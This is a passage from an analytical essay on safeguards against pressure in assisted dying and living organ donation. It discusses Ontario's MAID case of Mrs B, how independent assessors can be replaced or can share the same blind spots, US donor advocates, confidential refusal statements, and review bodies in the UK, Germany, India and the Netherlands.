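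When considering pressure, members noted that her husband had taken the lead in seeking MAID and that the files contained little to show that she had directed the process herself. He was also present at the assessments. The Christian Institute's *Woman fast-tracked for euthanasia after husband’s ‘caregiver burnout’* quotes the committee as wanting any such abrupt change of mind to be "discussed, understood, and documented". Right To Life UK's *Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals* adds that some members worried that MAID had been easier to arrange than the hospice care she had asked for first.

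Coelho, writing for herself rather than the committee, went further and argued that palliative and hospice teams should have returned urgently to help both husband and wife, and that the provider had not fully considered the effect of the husband's burnout.

The case history does not establish whether Mrs B died willingly, though several headlines say that she died against her will. Being refused a hospice bed may have changed her mind, and two practitioners accepted that day that the request was hers. But the case history does not explain why she changed her mind, and nobody seems to have asked her with her husband out of the room. The Office of the Chief Coroner of Ontario's *MAiD Death Review Committee Report 2024* (2024), a companion report, notes that reviewers had identified concerns in only a small number of Ontario's MAID deaths.

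The formal rules on independence might not have helped her. Nothing in the published history suggests that the later assessors supervised each other or stood to gain from her death, and the provider did not personally choose the third assessor. The Christian Post reports concern about whether the assessments were independent, given the pressure to proceed quickly. That pressure came from the provider's decision that the case was urgent. The same decision prevented the one practitioner who had heard her refuse from speaking to her again.

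### Replacing an assessor who disagrees

One good reason to allow a further opinion is that the assessor who refuses may be mistaken or overcautious, or may know too little about the patient's illness. If a refusal were final, one such assessor could leave a dying patient to endure weeks of suffering that the law allows her to avoid. Patients can seek another opinion about almost any other medical decision, and wanting one does not mean that a patient is under pressure. Canadian law lets a person apply again after a refusal. Victoria's 2017 Act lets the coordinating doctor refer the patient for a further consulting assessment if the first consulting doctor finds her ineligible, and the bill for England and Wales that MPs debated in 2025 would have allowed one such referral.

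Replacing an assessor who refuses can undo most of what the second assessor adds. Suppose, using invented rates, that each assessor wrongly approves 40% of pressured requests and wrongly refuses 10% of free ones, and that their errors are unrelated. The table shows what happens when a request needs two approvals but the patient, the provider or a relative may look for more assessors after a refusal.

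| Rule | Pressured requests approved | Free requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 40% | 10% |
| Two assessors, both must approve | 16% | 19% |
| Two approvals from up to three assessors | 35% | 3% |
| Two approvals from up to four assessors | 52% | 0.4% |

With three assessors, a pressured request succeeds if at least two of them miss the pressure. The chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 28.8%, and the chance that all three do is 6.4%, for a total of 35.2%. The chance with one assessor is 40%, so allowing a single replacement protects the patient only slightly better than using one assessor, and allowing two replacements protects her less well than using one.

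The last column also gives a reason to allow replacement. When two assessors must both approve, they refuse nearly one in five people whose wish is free. Allowing one replacement reduces this to about one in 35. An absolute ban on replacement would be hard to defend unless assessors seldom refused such people.

The table assumes that the replacement knows nothing of the first assessor's concerns, which is avoidable. An assessor who learns that a colleague suspects the husband can ask about him. In Mrs B's case, it is unclear how much the third assessor knew of the first assessor's concerns. A better rule would have the replacement interview the patient alone, then read the reasons for the refusal, talk to the colleague who refused, and return to the patient with any remaining questions. The replacement would then form their own view before hearing the objection, but would still have to answer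 it in writing.

The grounds for an objection also matter. If an assessor refuses because he thinks the illness is curable, a specialist can settle the question from the scans, and little is lost by setting the assessor's opinion aside. An objection based on what the patient said is harder to set aside, because only the person who heard her knows how she said it. The first assessor had heard Mrs B withdraw her request, and approval from someone who was not there does not resolve that objection.

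According to The Christian Post, the committee held that disagreement between assessors should lead to more consultation or a delay, not a faster process. Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* reports that the federal bill on advance requests would require a 30-day pause whenever assessors are uncertain whether consent is still valid. Thirty days would be far too long for many Track 1 patients, half of whom might not live that long once acutely ill. But the first assessor asked for only one day, and a hospital had found the patient stable that morning. The provider may have been thinking of her suffering rather than how long she had left. If so, the question was whether a palliative team could have kept her comfortable overnight.

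### When two assessors miss the same cases

The 16% in the table assumes that one assessor's misses have nothing to do with the other's. Real assessors tend to miss the same people. If p is the share of pressured cases that each assessor misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the correlation is 0, a miss by one assessor doesn't change the chance that the other will miss, and if it is 1, they always miss the same cases. When each assessor has a 40% chance of missing the pressure (p) and the correlation (ρ) is 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. Once the first assessor has missed it, the second has a 70% chance of missing it too, rather than 40%.

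| Correlation between misses | Both assessors miss | Missed cases out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 14 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 17 |
| 1 | 40% | 20 |

If an assessor misses 40% of cases involving pressure, a single assessor would miss 20 of the 50. A second assessor whose misses were independent of the first's would catch 12 of those 20, but one whose misses correlated with the first's at 0.5 would catch only 6. Nobody has measured the miss rate or the correlation, but a correlation of zero is implausible.

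Two assessors may make the same mistake partly because of the case itself. A patient who has rehearsed a cheerful story will tell it to both, and both will probably believe her. A second assessor who uses the same method won't fix this, but one who uses a different method might. If both talk to the patient with her husband in the room, as apparently happened with Mrs B, both miss the same evidence. One could instead see her alone at home while the other, with her permission, speaks to the nurse who visits every morning. American donor programmes divide the work in a similar way when they appoint both an advocate and a psychosocial evaluator.

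Assessors also tend to share an outlook. Doctors who think assisted dying is wrong mostly stay out of it, so those who assess requests generally accept the practice, and many will have taken the same courses and discussed cases at the same meetings. They may be more inclined to treat "I don't want to be a burden" as a considered value than as a warning sign. A group made up only of opponents would err the other way and refuse many freely made requests. The usual rules on independence do not cover this kind of similarity, and the European Court of Human Rights held in *Mortier v. Belgium* that shared ties to an end-of-life association did not by themselves show that doctors lacked independence.

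Pesut and colleagues recommend that Canadian regions without a system of case consultation adopt one. A colleague may well suggest a question the assessor had not thought of. But if the two assessors discuss the patient before either has reached a finding, the more confident one may persuade the other, and the file will then show two opinions when there was really only one. They can avoid this if each writes down a provisional finding before they talk.

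### Many cases in few hands

When the pool of assessors is small, two assessors are more likely to miss the same problems, and those shared oversights do more harm. Health Canada counted 2,266 MAID practitioners in 2024. Of these, 102 (4.5%) were responsible for 38.0% of Track 1 cases and 27.2% of Track 2 cases. They averaged about 59 Track 1 deaths each, while the other practitioners averaged between four and five. The 102 averaged about two Track 2 cases each, and none had more than 20.

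Experience should help. Someone who has assessed sixty families has a better idea of what an ordinary anxious husband sounds like, and may notice sooner when a husband is doing all the talking. A practitioner with four cases a year has little chance to learn this. But if a practitioner with sixty cases a year habitually interviews couples together, that habit affects many more patients.

The Health Canada figures cannot show how serious this is, because they count each practitioner's cases without identifying who gave the second opinion. A busy provider who works with a different colleague each time is much less worrying than two who always assess each other's patients. Provinces could check their own files for how often each pair of assessors shared a case and how often they disagreed. If a pair had shared two hundred cases without a disagreement, the coordination service would have good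 reason to start assigning their second assessors at random. That record would not prove that either assessor was careless, since most requests may be straightforward.

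## Giving the donor a separate advocate and a safe way to refuse

The two clinicians who assess a request for assisted dying have one patient to consider, but a transplant hospital has both a donor and a recipient, who may die without the donor's organ. *Minimum criteria ensure consistent evaluation*, an article on US donor rules, notes that the hospital caring for patients waiting for an organ is usually also the one that evaluates living donors and operates on them. A donor advocate is supposed to have no stake in whether the operation goes ahead.

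This conflict of interest can affect a donor even when everyone is honest. Suppose a kidney specialist has watched a man grow weaker on dialysis for two years when his sister offers to donate. The *Kidney Independent Living Donor Advocacy Training Documentation Manual* (2012), from NATCO, an organisation of transplant professionals, cites a study in which 25 of 80,347 American kidney donors died within 90 days of surgery, or about 3 in 10,000. The specialist can truthfully call that a very small risk or a real risk of death, and his choice of words may depend on how much he wants her to donate. The hospital also earns money and standing from transplants. In the Dutch group discussions, more donors reported pressure from doctors than from their families.

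### How the advocate became compulsory

The surgeon Joseph Murray assembled a separate team for the donor before the first living donor transplant, according to *The Independent Living Donor Advocate* (Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues, 2015), a guidance document from the American Society of Transplantation. For decades afterwards, no federal rule required American hospitals to do the same.

In 2000 representatives of the transplant community met to agree on ways to promote donors' welfare. Steel and Humar report in a slide presentation, *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, that the resulting consensus statement recommended an advocate "whose only focus is the best interest of the donor" and who could veto the donation, a recommendation which hospitals did not have to follow. After the liver donor Mike Hurewitz died in 2002, New York State reviewed how its hospitals cared for living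 donors, and a committee advising the federal health secretary then called on every transplant institution to provide an independent advocate.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, made the advocate compulsory in a rule that took effect on 28 June 2007, according to CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM)* (2024), but the rule did not include the veto.

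The OPTN, the national transplant network, also requires an advocate. Its current system of consent rules took effect for kidney donors in February 2013 and for other living donors in 2014 (OPTN, 2016). Under Policy 14 (OPTN, 2021), the psychosocial evaluator looks for pressure by exploring the donor's reasons for donating and relationship with the recipient. The advocate, who has a different role, gives the donor another chance to disclose pressure.

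### What the advocate does and what "independent" means

As of July 2026, the federal rule in eCFR's *Condition of participation* requires the advocate to represent and advise donors and protect their interests. The advocate must also respect the donor's decision and ensure that it is informed and free from coercion. These duties can conflict, because a donor under threat may insist that she wants to go ahead.

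CMS's guidance for hospital inspectors, in its December 2024 revision, describes the work in more detail:

- Besides the donation process and its risks, the advocate covers the possible costs to the donor, the recipient's likely outcome and any other treatment the recipient could have.
- The recipient should not be present, and the conversation must not address the recipient's needs.
- The advocate may suggest questions, a delay or more discussion with the family, but does not advise for or against donating.
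- If the donor decides not to donate, the advocate supports her and, where necessary, speaks to the team on her behalf.
- The donor's medical record should show what they discussed and how well she understood it.

More discussion with the family would help many donors, but it could harm a donor whose father is threatening him. An advocate should find out how the family treats the donor before suggesting more discussion.

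Under this guidance, the advocate's independence depends more on her work than on her employer. She and her supervisor may both work for the hospital, but she must not routinely take part in transplant activities and must be free from pressure to increase the number of transplants. She can complain to a third party if she believes the hospital is not protecting the donor's rights.

### The 2012 survey of advocates

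Five years after the federal rule, Steel, Dunlavy and colleagues (2012) published the most detailed picture of who was doing this job, *A National Survey of Independent Living Donor Advocates*. They contacted all 201 American centres that performed living donor surgery, and 120 advocates completed the survey. Most of the advocates were women, and the average age was 49. The table gives further results from Steel and Humar. Not everyone answered every question, and some categories overlap.

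| Subject | Advocates' answers |
|---|---|
| Profession | Nursing 36%, social work 33%, clergy 13%, psychology 4%, other 14% |
| Pay | Hired and paid by the transplant centre 41%, paid as part of other duties 47%, volunteer 6% |
| Evaluations they carried out | Advocate's evaluation only 48%, other evaluations as well 53% |
| Contact with donors | At screening 45%, during evaluation 80%, between evaluation and surgery 58%, after surgery 56% |
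| Selection meetings | Attended meetings on donors 54%, attended meetings on donors and recipients 39%, did not attend 7.5% |

Transplant teams often appointed somebody they already worked with, so many advocates owed their position to the people whose decisions they might have to oppose. When asked what made them independent, some advocates said they had no vested interest in the surgery, while one answered "Independent in my title only". Some learned the job from a member of the transplant team, others learned it from workshops or reading, and some reported little or no training.

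Advocates said they declined donors because of coercion and suspected payment, but also because of medical problems, psychiatric diagnoses and low socioeconomic status. Doctors and psychosocial evaluators already assess medical and psychiatric problems, and poverty alone does not show that anyone has pressured a donor. Steel and colleagues found that advocates rarely declined donors on grounds specific to the advocate's role. This may be because most donors who reached an advocate were willing, or because reluctant donors had already withdrawn or hid their doubts.

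When advocates and teams disagreed, some consulted an ethics committee or talked until they reached a consensus. At some centres the transplant director decided, and at others the advocate did. Only a minority of advocates had a veto, and some did not know that one was possible.

Their answers about money also varied. About 65% considered it acceptable for a recipient to replace wages the donor lost while recovering, and 25% accepted $5,000 for expenses related to the donation. Only 3% accepted a holiday with the recipient's family. Federal law permits payment for lost wages, but roughly a third of those who answered did not accept it. A donor's chance of approval could depend on which advocate the hospital appointed.

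### Choosing an advocate and deciding what she may do

The survey gave professional bodies a reason to offer clearer advice. In *The development of practice guidelines for independent living donor advocates*, Steel's group published recommendations that it called aspirational. Hays and colleagues followed with seven recommendations. They want advocates to be chosen for their skills rather than their profession, to be properly trained, to focus on informed consent, and to stay involved throughout the donor's care. They also ask each hospital to explain openly how it keeps the advocate independent. Because nobody had compared outcomes under different arrangements, they mostly describe the advantages and drawbacks of each.

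#### Inside or outside the hospital

An advocate who works in the hospital knows how the programme operates and can raise a donor's concern the same day, but she may hesitate to oppose colleagues who influence her career. Hospitals can instead use an outside advocate. The Living Bank's *Our Telehealth ILDA Services* advertises transplant social workers who advocate for donors in Houston and, by telehealth, elsewhere in the United States. An outside advocate needs more time to learn the programme, and a hospital that pays for the service can stop buying it.

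Hays and colleagues would accept a hospital employee as the advocate if she can turn to a supervisor outside the transplant programme. For example, the directors of transplantation and social work could supervise her jointly. This is safer than the procedure in NATCO's manual, under which the advocate takes concerns to the donor coordinator and then to the programme's administrator, who decides whether they go any further. If the administrator is the problem, the advocate has no one else to turn to.

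CMS briefly took a stricter approach, with guidance that barred advocates from any association with the transplant programme, even a temporary one. Blumberg (2019), president of the American Society of Transplantation, objected in a letter, *CMS Interpretive Guidelines Related to Independent Living Donor Advocate or Advocate Team*, that advocates need exposure to transplantation to do the job well. Her society represents the professionals who would have had to rearrange their programmes, but the argument has some force, since an advocate who does not understand the operation cannot tell whether the donor does.

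The December 2024 guidance allows donor advocates to do occasional transplant work. It is less clear about whether a social worker who looks after lung recipients can also act as an advocate for kidney donors. Hays and colleagues would allow this, and some inspectors had accepted it, but the guidance rules out routine transplant work "for any given organ type". An inspector could read that phrase as forbidding the arrangement.

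#### One advocate or a team

*The independent donor advocate and the independent donor advocate team* describes a debate over whether donors should have one advocate or several. A team can combine a nurse's knowledge of surgical risk with a social worker's knowledge of families. But a frightened donor may find it easier to confide in one person she has met before. Team members may also each assume that someone else has asked about pressure, so a hospital that uses a team should make one member responsible for asking.

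#### Before or after the medical tests

The 2019 guidance also required the advocate to interview every potential donor before the evaluation began. Blumberg replied that most people who enquire never complete the evaluation, and that at that stage they have learned too little for an advocate to check their understanding. Both points are sound, but an early conversation also gives a reluctant donor a chance to leave when it is easiest, before her family hears that she is a match.

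Hays and colleagues want the assessment to come late enough to test what the donor has learned and early enough to help her decide. They doubt that one meeting is always enough. In a short private call at the start, the advocate could explain how the donor can withdraw and what her family would be told. This would help a reluctant donor and take little of the advocate's time. A full interview could follow once the donor knows the risks.

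#### Advice or a veto

Hays and colleagues conclude that an advocate needs a narrow veto. She could stop a donation if the donor was unwilling, at high risk of coercion or uninformed about the risks, but could not overrule the doctors on medical grounds. Steel and Humar also favour a veto. Opponents prefer a team decision, because other members may know things about the donor that the advocate does not.

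An advocate's veto can only prevent a donation, so a hospital cannot use it to push a reluctant donor into surgery. But it can also prevent a willing donor from saving her brother. Her own advocate is then opposing her, so she needs someone else to argue for her. Hays and colleagues recommend an appeal, which would be fairer if the donor could bring a new advocate.

The survey suggests this problem is real. Steel's group asked advocates to imagine a donor who understood the risks, wanted to proceed and had the approval of the medical and psychosocial teams, although the advocate thought surgery would harm her. About half would not approve. Published accounts put the share who would approve at either 20% or 29%. Nothing in the example suggests the donor is under pressure, so a refusal would be wrong as a judgement of voluntariness. It might still be defensible as a way to protect her health,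 but the advocate would then be doing a doctor's job.

A later study, *Ethical Challenges in Independent Living Donor Advocacy* (Vittone and Crowell, 2021), surveyed advocates on a National Kidney Foundation email list. The 34 who replied rated their duty to protect the donor above their duty to advocate for her and ranked avoiding harm as their main ethical principle. They considered doubts about a donor's decision-making capacity to be the most serious ethical challenge. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent all advocates, but their answers are consistent with the earlier result.

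Donors have a reason to hide doubts from an advocate who might stop them from donating. They may also misunderstand who will hear what they say. Under NATCO's manual, the advocate confirms that the donor knows all communication is confidential, but Hays and colleagues expect the advocate's findings to reach the donor team and enter the donor's record. Before asking about pressure, the advocate should explain who will see these findings. Hospitals should also discuss donors and recipients separately at selection meetings, so that the recipient's team doesn't learn why a donor wants to withdraw.

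### The general statement of unsuitability

A right to withdraw is of little use to a donor whose family will punish her for using it. Many programmes therefore offer to describe her to the recipient only as "not a suitable donor". Hays and colleagues want the advocate to help any donor who asks for this, and to discuss with her what the recipient will hear. A programme might say, "We have finished our evaluation and your sister is not a suitable donor. We never discuss the reasons with anyone except the donor."

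This would let the man with the threatening father refuse without his father or sister learning that he had a choice, and his job and flat would be safer. But he has to know that the offer exists before he risks telling anyone the truth. Programmes should explain it to every donor at first contact, because mentioning it only to those who seem reluctant will miss the ones who hide their reluctance well.

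A general statement is different from a false medical excuse, such as telling the recipient that the donor has a weak kidney. An invented diagnosis can make relatives fear that they have inherited the same condition, and may discourage one of them from donating. Another doctor may also find nothing wrong and expose the lie. Most importantly, the lie would come from the same hospital that the recipient has to trust about his own treatment.

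Mary Simmerling and colleagues discuss such excuses in *When Duties Collide* (2007) as a conflict between the duty to help the donor and the duty to tell the truth. The general statement avoids an outright lie, because willingness is a condition of donation and a person who does not want to donate is therefore unsuitable. But most recipients will take "unsuitable" to mean that the doctors found a medical problem, and this misunderstanding is largely what protects the donor. A doctor who chooses the statement to create that false belief can still deceive the recipient, even though the statement is true.

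Lainie Friedman Ross's *What the Medical Excuse Teaches Us About the Potential Living Donor as Patient* (2010) focuses on the potential donor's status as a patient. A doctor would not tell one patient why another had refused an operation, even if they were siblings. If a potential donor has the same claim to confidentiality, the recipient is entitled to know that this kidney is unavailable, so that he can look for another, but not to know why. This is a strong reason for the hospital to withhold the explanation, but it does not by itself justify telling the recipient something the hospital expects him to misunderstand.

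Programmes can remove most of the deception by telling every recipient at the outset that "unsuitable" may refer to medical, psychological or personal reasons, and that they never say which. This gives the donor somewhat less protection, because a suspicious family then has grounds to wonder whether the donor refused.

How much protection remains depends partly on what other donors tell their families. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people leave a programme, 80 for medical reasons and 20 because they do not want to donate. If all 100 families hear only the general statement, each can reasonably put the chance of a refusal at 20%. But if 60 of the 80 tell their relatives what the doctors found, and nobody who refused invents an illness, 40 donors remain who have given no reason, and half of them refused. The chance of a refusal among those 40 is therefore 50%, even though the hospital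 has kept every donor's reason confidential.

The advocate should therefore help the donor prepare an answer to the question "What did they find?" The donor could say that the hospital has ruled him out and that he does not want to discuss his health. The advocate can also help donors who would rather tell the family themselves that they have decided not to donate. The hospital should not press donors to do this, because some could lose their homes if the family knew they had refused.

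The statement also works less well against people who will not accept it. In the Ekweremadu case, the doctor hid C's refusal by promising to call him medically unsuitable, but another specialist still examined C while the conspirators were keeping him. A donor in that position needs help from the police or a safeguarding team as well as a discreet way to refuse.

### When "not a match" is no longer an excuse

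Donors once had a simpler way out. If a woman's blood group or tissue type did not match her husband's, the hospital could truthfully say so, and that usually ended the matter without her having to say whether she was disappointed or relieved.

A donor who doesn't match her husband may still be able to help him through a paired exchange. Suppose she has blood group A and her husband has group B, while in another couple the donor has group B and the patient has group A. She can give a kidney to the other couple's patient, and that patient's partner can give one to her husband. Her husband may ask why she won't join, since she had already offered him a kidney. If she had been hoping for a mismatch, she then has to refuse openly or go ahead.

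Dew, Boneysteele and DiMartini (2014), in *Unrelated Donors*, report that exchange donors made up about 9% of American living kidney donors in 2012. This figure counts people who donated, so it does not show how many mismatched donors felt unable to decline. A donor may also have good reasons to be willing to donate directly to her husband but not to enter an exchange. She may worry that the kidney he receives will be worse than hers, or that the other donor will withdraw.

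The general statement still works here if the programme words it carefully. "Not a match" applies to only one recipient, so the family may ask about an exchange, while "not a suitable donor" rules out donation to anybody. A programme that routinely tells couples together about a mismatch leaves a reluctant donor without that excuse. If she hears the result alone, the programme can ask whether she wants to consider an exchange before raising the idea with her husband. If she says no, the programme need only tell him that she is unsuitable.

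Donors in a paired exchange also need a separate conversation about pressure, because agreeing to give a kidney to a husband does not mean agreeing to give one to a stranger. Dew and colleagues list these donors among those who often need a fuller psychosocial evaluation, and OPTN policy has a separate section on their consent. Hays and colleagues named the advocate's role in paired exchange as a subject for research, so hospitals had little evidence to base a special procedure on.

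The pressure can increase once a programme has found a match. If one donor withdraws from an exchange of three pairs, all three transplants may fall through, and she may feel responsible for two patients she has never met. Programmes often operate on all the donors in a small exchange at the same time, so that nobody can withdraw after their own partner has received a kidney. But in some longer chains, a donor whose husband has already had his transplant may wait weeks before giving her own kidney to the next patient. She can still refuse, but by then everyone involved sees her as owing a kidney. The advocate should speak to her again in private shortly before surgery, and the programme should have a plan for the next patient that does not rely on making her feel guilty.

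## Sending the case to an outside body

A donor advocate usually works for the hospital that will carry out the transplant, and the two assessors of an assisted dying request may have worked together on dozens of cases. Some legal systems therefore add a regulator, commission or panel that takes no part in the patient's care. This outside body normally decides before the operation in living donation, but in assisted dying it more often examines the file after the person has died.

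### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

A body that decides beforehand can still question the person and can stop the operation or the death. But everybody has to wait for its answer, including the large majority who agree freely. If the body doesn't exist yet, nobody can go ahead. In June 2025, Ireland changed its law to let people donate an organ to a stranger if an independent panel approves. A year later the panel was still not operating, according to Medical Independent (2026), so no such donation could take place.

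Review afterwards does not delay the patient's case, and the reviewers can spend weeks on a difficult file. However, they cannot interview the patient, and they rely heavily on an account written by the doctor who acted. If the doctor did not notice a daughter's threats, the account will not mention them. The prospect of review gives doctors a reason to follow the rules, but it does little to deter relatives, because the reviewers judge the doctor's conduct.

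Bodies that review cases afterwards are better placed to learn from mistakes. They can compare hundreds of files and publish the instructive ones. The public knows about Mrs B only because Ontario's chief coroner reviews deaths after MAID. A body that approves cases in advance gets much less feedback, because a donor who lied about being under pressure has little reason to return and admit it, and a donor it wrongly refused may not contact it again.

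### The UK's Human Tissue Authority

In the UK, it is an offence to remove an organ from a living person for transplant unless the conditions for Human Tissue Authority approval are met. The donor's doctor refers the case, and an independent assessor sees the donor and recipient separately and together, then reports to the authority. The decision-makers do not normally meet the donor. If they need more information, they can ask the donor or recipient, but they usually ask the assessor or the hospital's donor coordinator.

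Staff decide most cases, and panels of three board members decide the rest. The Human Tissue Authority's *HTA Policy for the assessment of living organ donation cases* (2024), a draft written in 2023, lists the cases that go to a panel. The law reserves paired and pooled exchanges, gifts to strangers, and donations by children or by adults who lack capacity. The board has also kept some decisions for itself, including these:

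- The donor is coming from abroad to give to a particular person, with no evidence of a family tie or an existing friendship.
- The donor depends on the recipient for money, for example as an employee or tenant, and they have no other relationship.
- The organ is something other than a kidney or part of a liver.

Staff can also refer any other case that worries them. The man with the threatening father fits none of the categories, because he depends on his father and not on the sister who needs the kidney. Staff would decide his case from the documents alone unless the assessor had noticed a problem, so the panel gives him no extra protection if the assessor misses the threats.

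Under the policy, the authority considers whether any circumstance prevents it from being satisfied that the donor is acting freely. It does not need evidence that pressure is absent. Before refusing a case on this ground, it takes independent legal advice on whether its evidence is adequate. This protects willing donors from a refusal based on a hunch, but makes refusing a case more work than approving one.

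The Human Tissue Authority approved 1,115 living donations in the year to March 2025, compared with 1,119 the year before. Its board approved 26% of them and its staff the other 74% (*Chief Executive's Report*, Human Tissue Authority, 2025). It announced 104 approvals for March 2026 and 81 for April (Human Tissue Authority, 2026). Its latest published count of refusals covering several years, given in reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (Human Tissue Authority, 2022), was zero for January 2017 to December 2021. The authority may still have stopped some donations, because donors can withdraw before a decision. A refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a check works.

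The delay is short. The Human Tissue Authority aims to act on staff cases within five working days and panel cases within ten. Its *HTA Performance Report* (2025) shows that it met these targets in 96% of cases in April 2025 and in all cases for the next five months. The targets run from when the authority receives the case, so they exclude the time needed to arrange the assessor's interviews. A further week or two matters little to most kidney donors but would be too long for many Canadians who ask for MAID near the end of life.

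A national regulator can also use information that no hospital has. The Human Tissue Authority's *2023/24 review* describes how the authority worked with UK Visas and Immigration on visa applications that might involve trafficking for organs, and received figures on how many of these applications were approved or rejected. This could help prevent a repeat of the Ekweremadu case, but not pressure within a family that already lives in the UK.

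### Germany's living donation commissions

German law requires a commission to give an opinion before any living donation. Each state organises its own commission, usually through the medical association. It must say whether there are well-founded signs that the donor's consent is not voluntary or that someone is trading in the organ. In practice the British regulator also mostly looks for grounds for concern, although the law requires it to be satisfied that the consent is valid.

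The commission hears the donor directly, unlike the British decision-makers. In Hesse, a lawyer qualified to be a judge chairs the commission, and the other members are a doctor independent of the transplant and a specialist in psychosomatic medicine. If the donor does not speak German, the commission brings in an interpreter who is not a relative or acquaintance. The Hessisches Ärzteblatt's *25 Jahre Kommission „Lebendspende“* (2026) reports that the commission examined 1,019 applications between 2001 and November 2025 and rejected two, both for kidney donations. The commission holds ten or eleven hearings a year, so a couple who just miss one may wait about a month for the next.

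Saxony's commission handled 43 applications in 2025, the same number as in 2024, and met on 19 dates. The Sächsische Landesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* mentions no refusals. The state keeps four sets of members available and holds a yearly meeting so that all four treat similar cases alike.

Hospitals turn some donors away before a commission sees them. *Resilience and quality of life in 161 living kidney donors before nephrectomy* (Erim, Kahraman and colleagues, 2015) describes the process in Essen, where two specialists interview the donor and recipient separately and later meet them together before sending the donor to the commission. Of 154 people who wanted to donate between 2009 and 2012, the hospital excluded 12 on psychosocial grounds. Two could not decide even after counselling, and one asked for a medical excuse so that he could refuse without offending his relative. A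 voluntariness check is meant to find such people, and the hospital found them in confidential interviews before they reached the commission of a lawyer and two doctors. The study only included people who spoke good German and lived permanently in Germany, so it left out many of the people for whom interviews work least well.

The Hessian journal describes one of the refusals. A woman wanted to give a kidney to her daughter-in-law, who was separated from the woman's son and was the mother of her grandchild. The psychosomatic specialist asked whether she would still donate if the grandchild did not exist, and she immediately said no. The commission concluded that her donation would not be voluntary.

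Her answer is weak evidence for that. A grandmother who gives a kidney so that a child can keep his mother has a reason of her own, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone was controlling her. Her answer is relevant to a different rule, that an unrelated donor must have an obvious personal bond with the recipient. The commission may have been right to apply that rule strictly. But it treated a weak bond as a lack of free will, and so refused a woman who was probably acting freely according to the theories of Nelson and Appelbaum.

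In the second case, a woman on methadone treatment came to the hearing drunk because she was so nervous about giving a kidney to her half-sister. The commission objected for the time being and recommended treatment for her addiction. More than a year later, with her half-sister still waiting for the kidney, the woman came back sober and still wanting to donate, and the commission had no concerns. The temporary refusal mainly addressed a problem of capacity, but her renewed offer was also good evidence that the wish was her own.

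### Indian refusals that the courts overturned

In India, an authorisation committee must approve any organ donation between people who are not near relatives, and any between near relatives if one is a foreigner. The committees exist mainly to stop the sale of organs. In 2026, three high courts ruled against refusals or grounds for refusal.

The Madras case concerned a boy from Bangladesh with kidney failure. His parents brought him to a hospital in Chennai, which in November 2025 advised a transplant, and his mother was a suitable donor. Political unrest in Bangladesh delayed the certificate authenticating the family's documents until 15 February 2026. The committee then questioned the parents through an interpreter, and they gave different answers about where they had married. It rejected the application because they had not proved they were married.

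According to The Indian Express (2026), the judge held that the marriage was irrelevant and that the only question was whether the boy was the donor's son, which the committee did not appear to doubt. He wrote that a committee should try to find out the truth rather than look for a reason to reject, and on 29 May he ordered it to give permission immediately. Bar and Bench's *Madras HC allows Bangladeshi mother to donate kidney to son* reports that he also found the committee's approach insensitive. When he gave the order, the boy had been on dialysis far from home, and six months had passed since doctors advised the transplant, over three of them after the certificate arrived.

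A family friend offered a kidney to a bedridden man in Calcutta. A state lawyer told the court that the hospital had submitted the proposal on 29 October 2025. The verification committee reported the following May that it could find no "special reason" for the friend's offer, and after a hearing on 9 June an official told the man's wife orally that the proposal had been rejected. The Indian Express reports that the judge quashed the decision on 30 July, nine months after the hospital submitted the proposal, because the committee had considered only the friend's interview and ignored her documents. He did not approve the transplant himself, but gave the committee a week to decide again.

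The same court later set aside another refusal, in a case where a driver's wife wanted to donate a kidney to her husband's employer (Das (2026), *Calcutta High Court Allows Kidney Donation By Driver's Wife To Employer*, reported on 6 October). In Kerala, the high court held that a committee may not reject a man's application to donate a kidney merely because his wife had given one several years earlier (Anamika MJ (2026), *Wife's Past Kidney Donation Can't Be Ground To Reject Husband's Kidney Donation*). A committee that suspects a couple of selling their kidneys needs more evidence than the fact that both have offered one.

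A ruling against a committee does not prove that the donor was free. A court may find the committee's reasoning poor and still send a pressured woman to surgery. The mother in Madras is the most convincing example of a false alarm, because she was refused for a reason unrelated to her willingness. The driver's wife is much harder to judge. Her household's income depended on the man who needed her kidney, and in Britain a donation like hers would probably go to a three-member panel.

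### A ring that got past the committee

In the Madras case, the state's lawyer asked the court to leave such decisions to the expert committee because organ trafficking in India is widespread. His concern about trafficking was well founded. In June 2016 police in Delhi arrested members of a ring that had supplied paid kidney donors to patients at Indraprastha Apollo, one of the city's best-known private hospitals. Those arrested included assistants to the hospital's kidney doctors. According to the police, the ring forged papers identifying the donors as relatives of the patients, and the hospital's authorisation committee had approved the transplants. The hospital said it had followed the required procedure and the ring had deceived it.

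The Madras judge told committees that if a couple's documents support their claim but their answers contradict it, they should normally believe the documents. That is fair to a frightened couple speaking through an interpreter, but it would also have helped the Delhi ring, whose documents were its strongest evidence. Even the certificate in the Madras case, an apostille, confirms only that an official document comes from the authority named on it, so the certificate can be genuine even if somebody lied to get the document.

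A stricter committee would therefore catch more rings but also delay more children. Better questions could help it catch more rings while delaying fewer children. Asking where a couple held their wedding is a poor test, since relatives misremember such things and a coached pair can memorise them. A committee would learn more by asking how the idea of donating came up and who the donor depends on for money.

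### Dutch and Belgian review after death

A Dutch doctor who has provided an assisted death must report it to the municipal pathologist, who sends the file to one of five regional committees. A lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist review each case. They read the reporting doctor's account and the independent consultant's opinion, and can ask either of them for more information. If they find that the reporting doctor broke the rules, they inform the prosecutors and the health inspectorate. For 2024 the committees counted 9,958 reported deaths and found a breach in six.

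One finding by a Dutch review committee changed practice in the Netherlands. In 2016 a nursing home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on an earlier written request. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman stirred and tried to get up, her family held her while the doctor finished. The committee found a breach, and the case led to the first prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 act. The court acquitted her, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled on how far a doctor may rely on such a request. Other doctors learned what had happened from the committee's published judgment and what the law allowed from the Supreme Court's ruling, but both came too late to help the woman.

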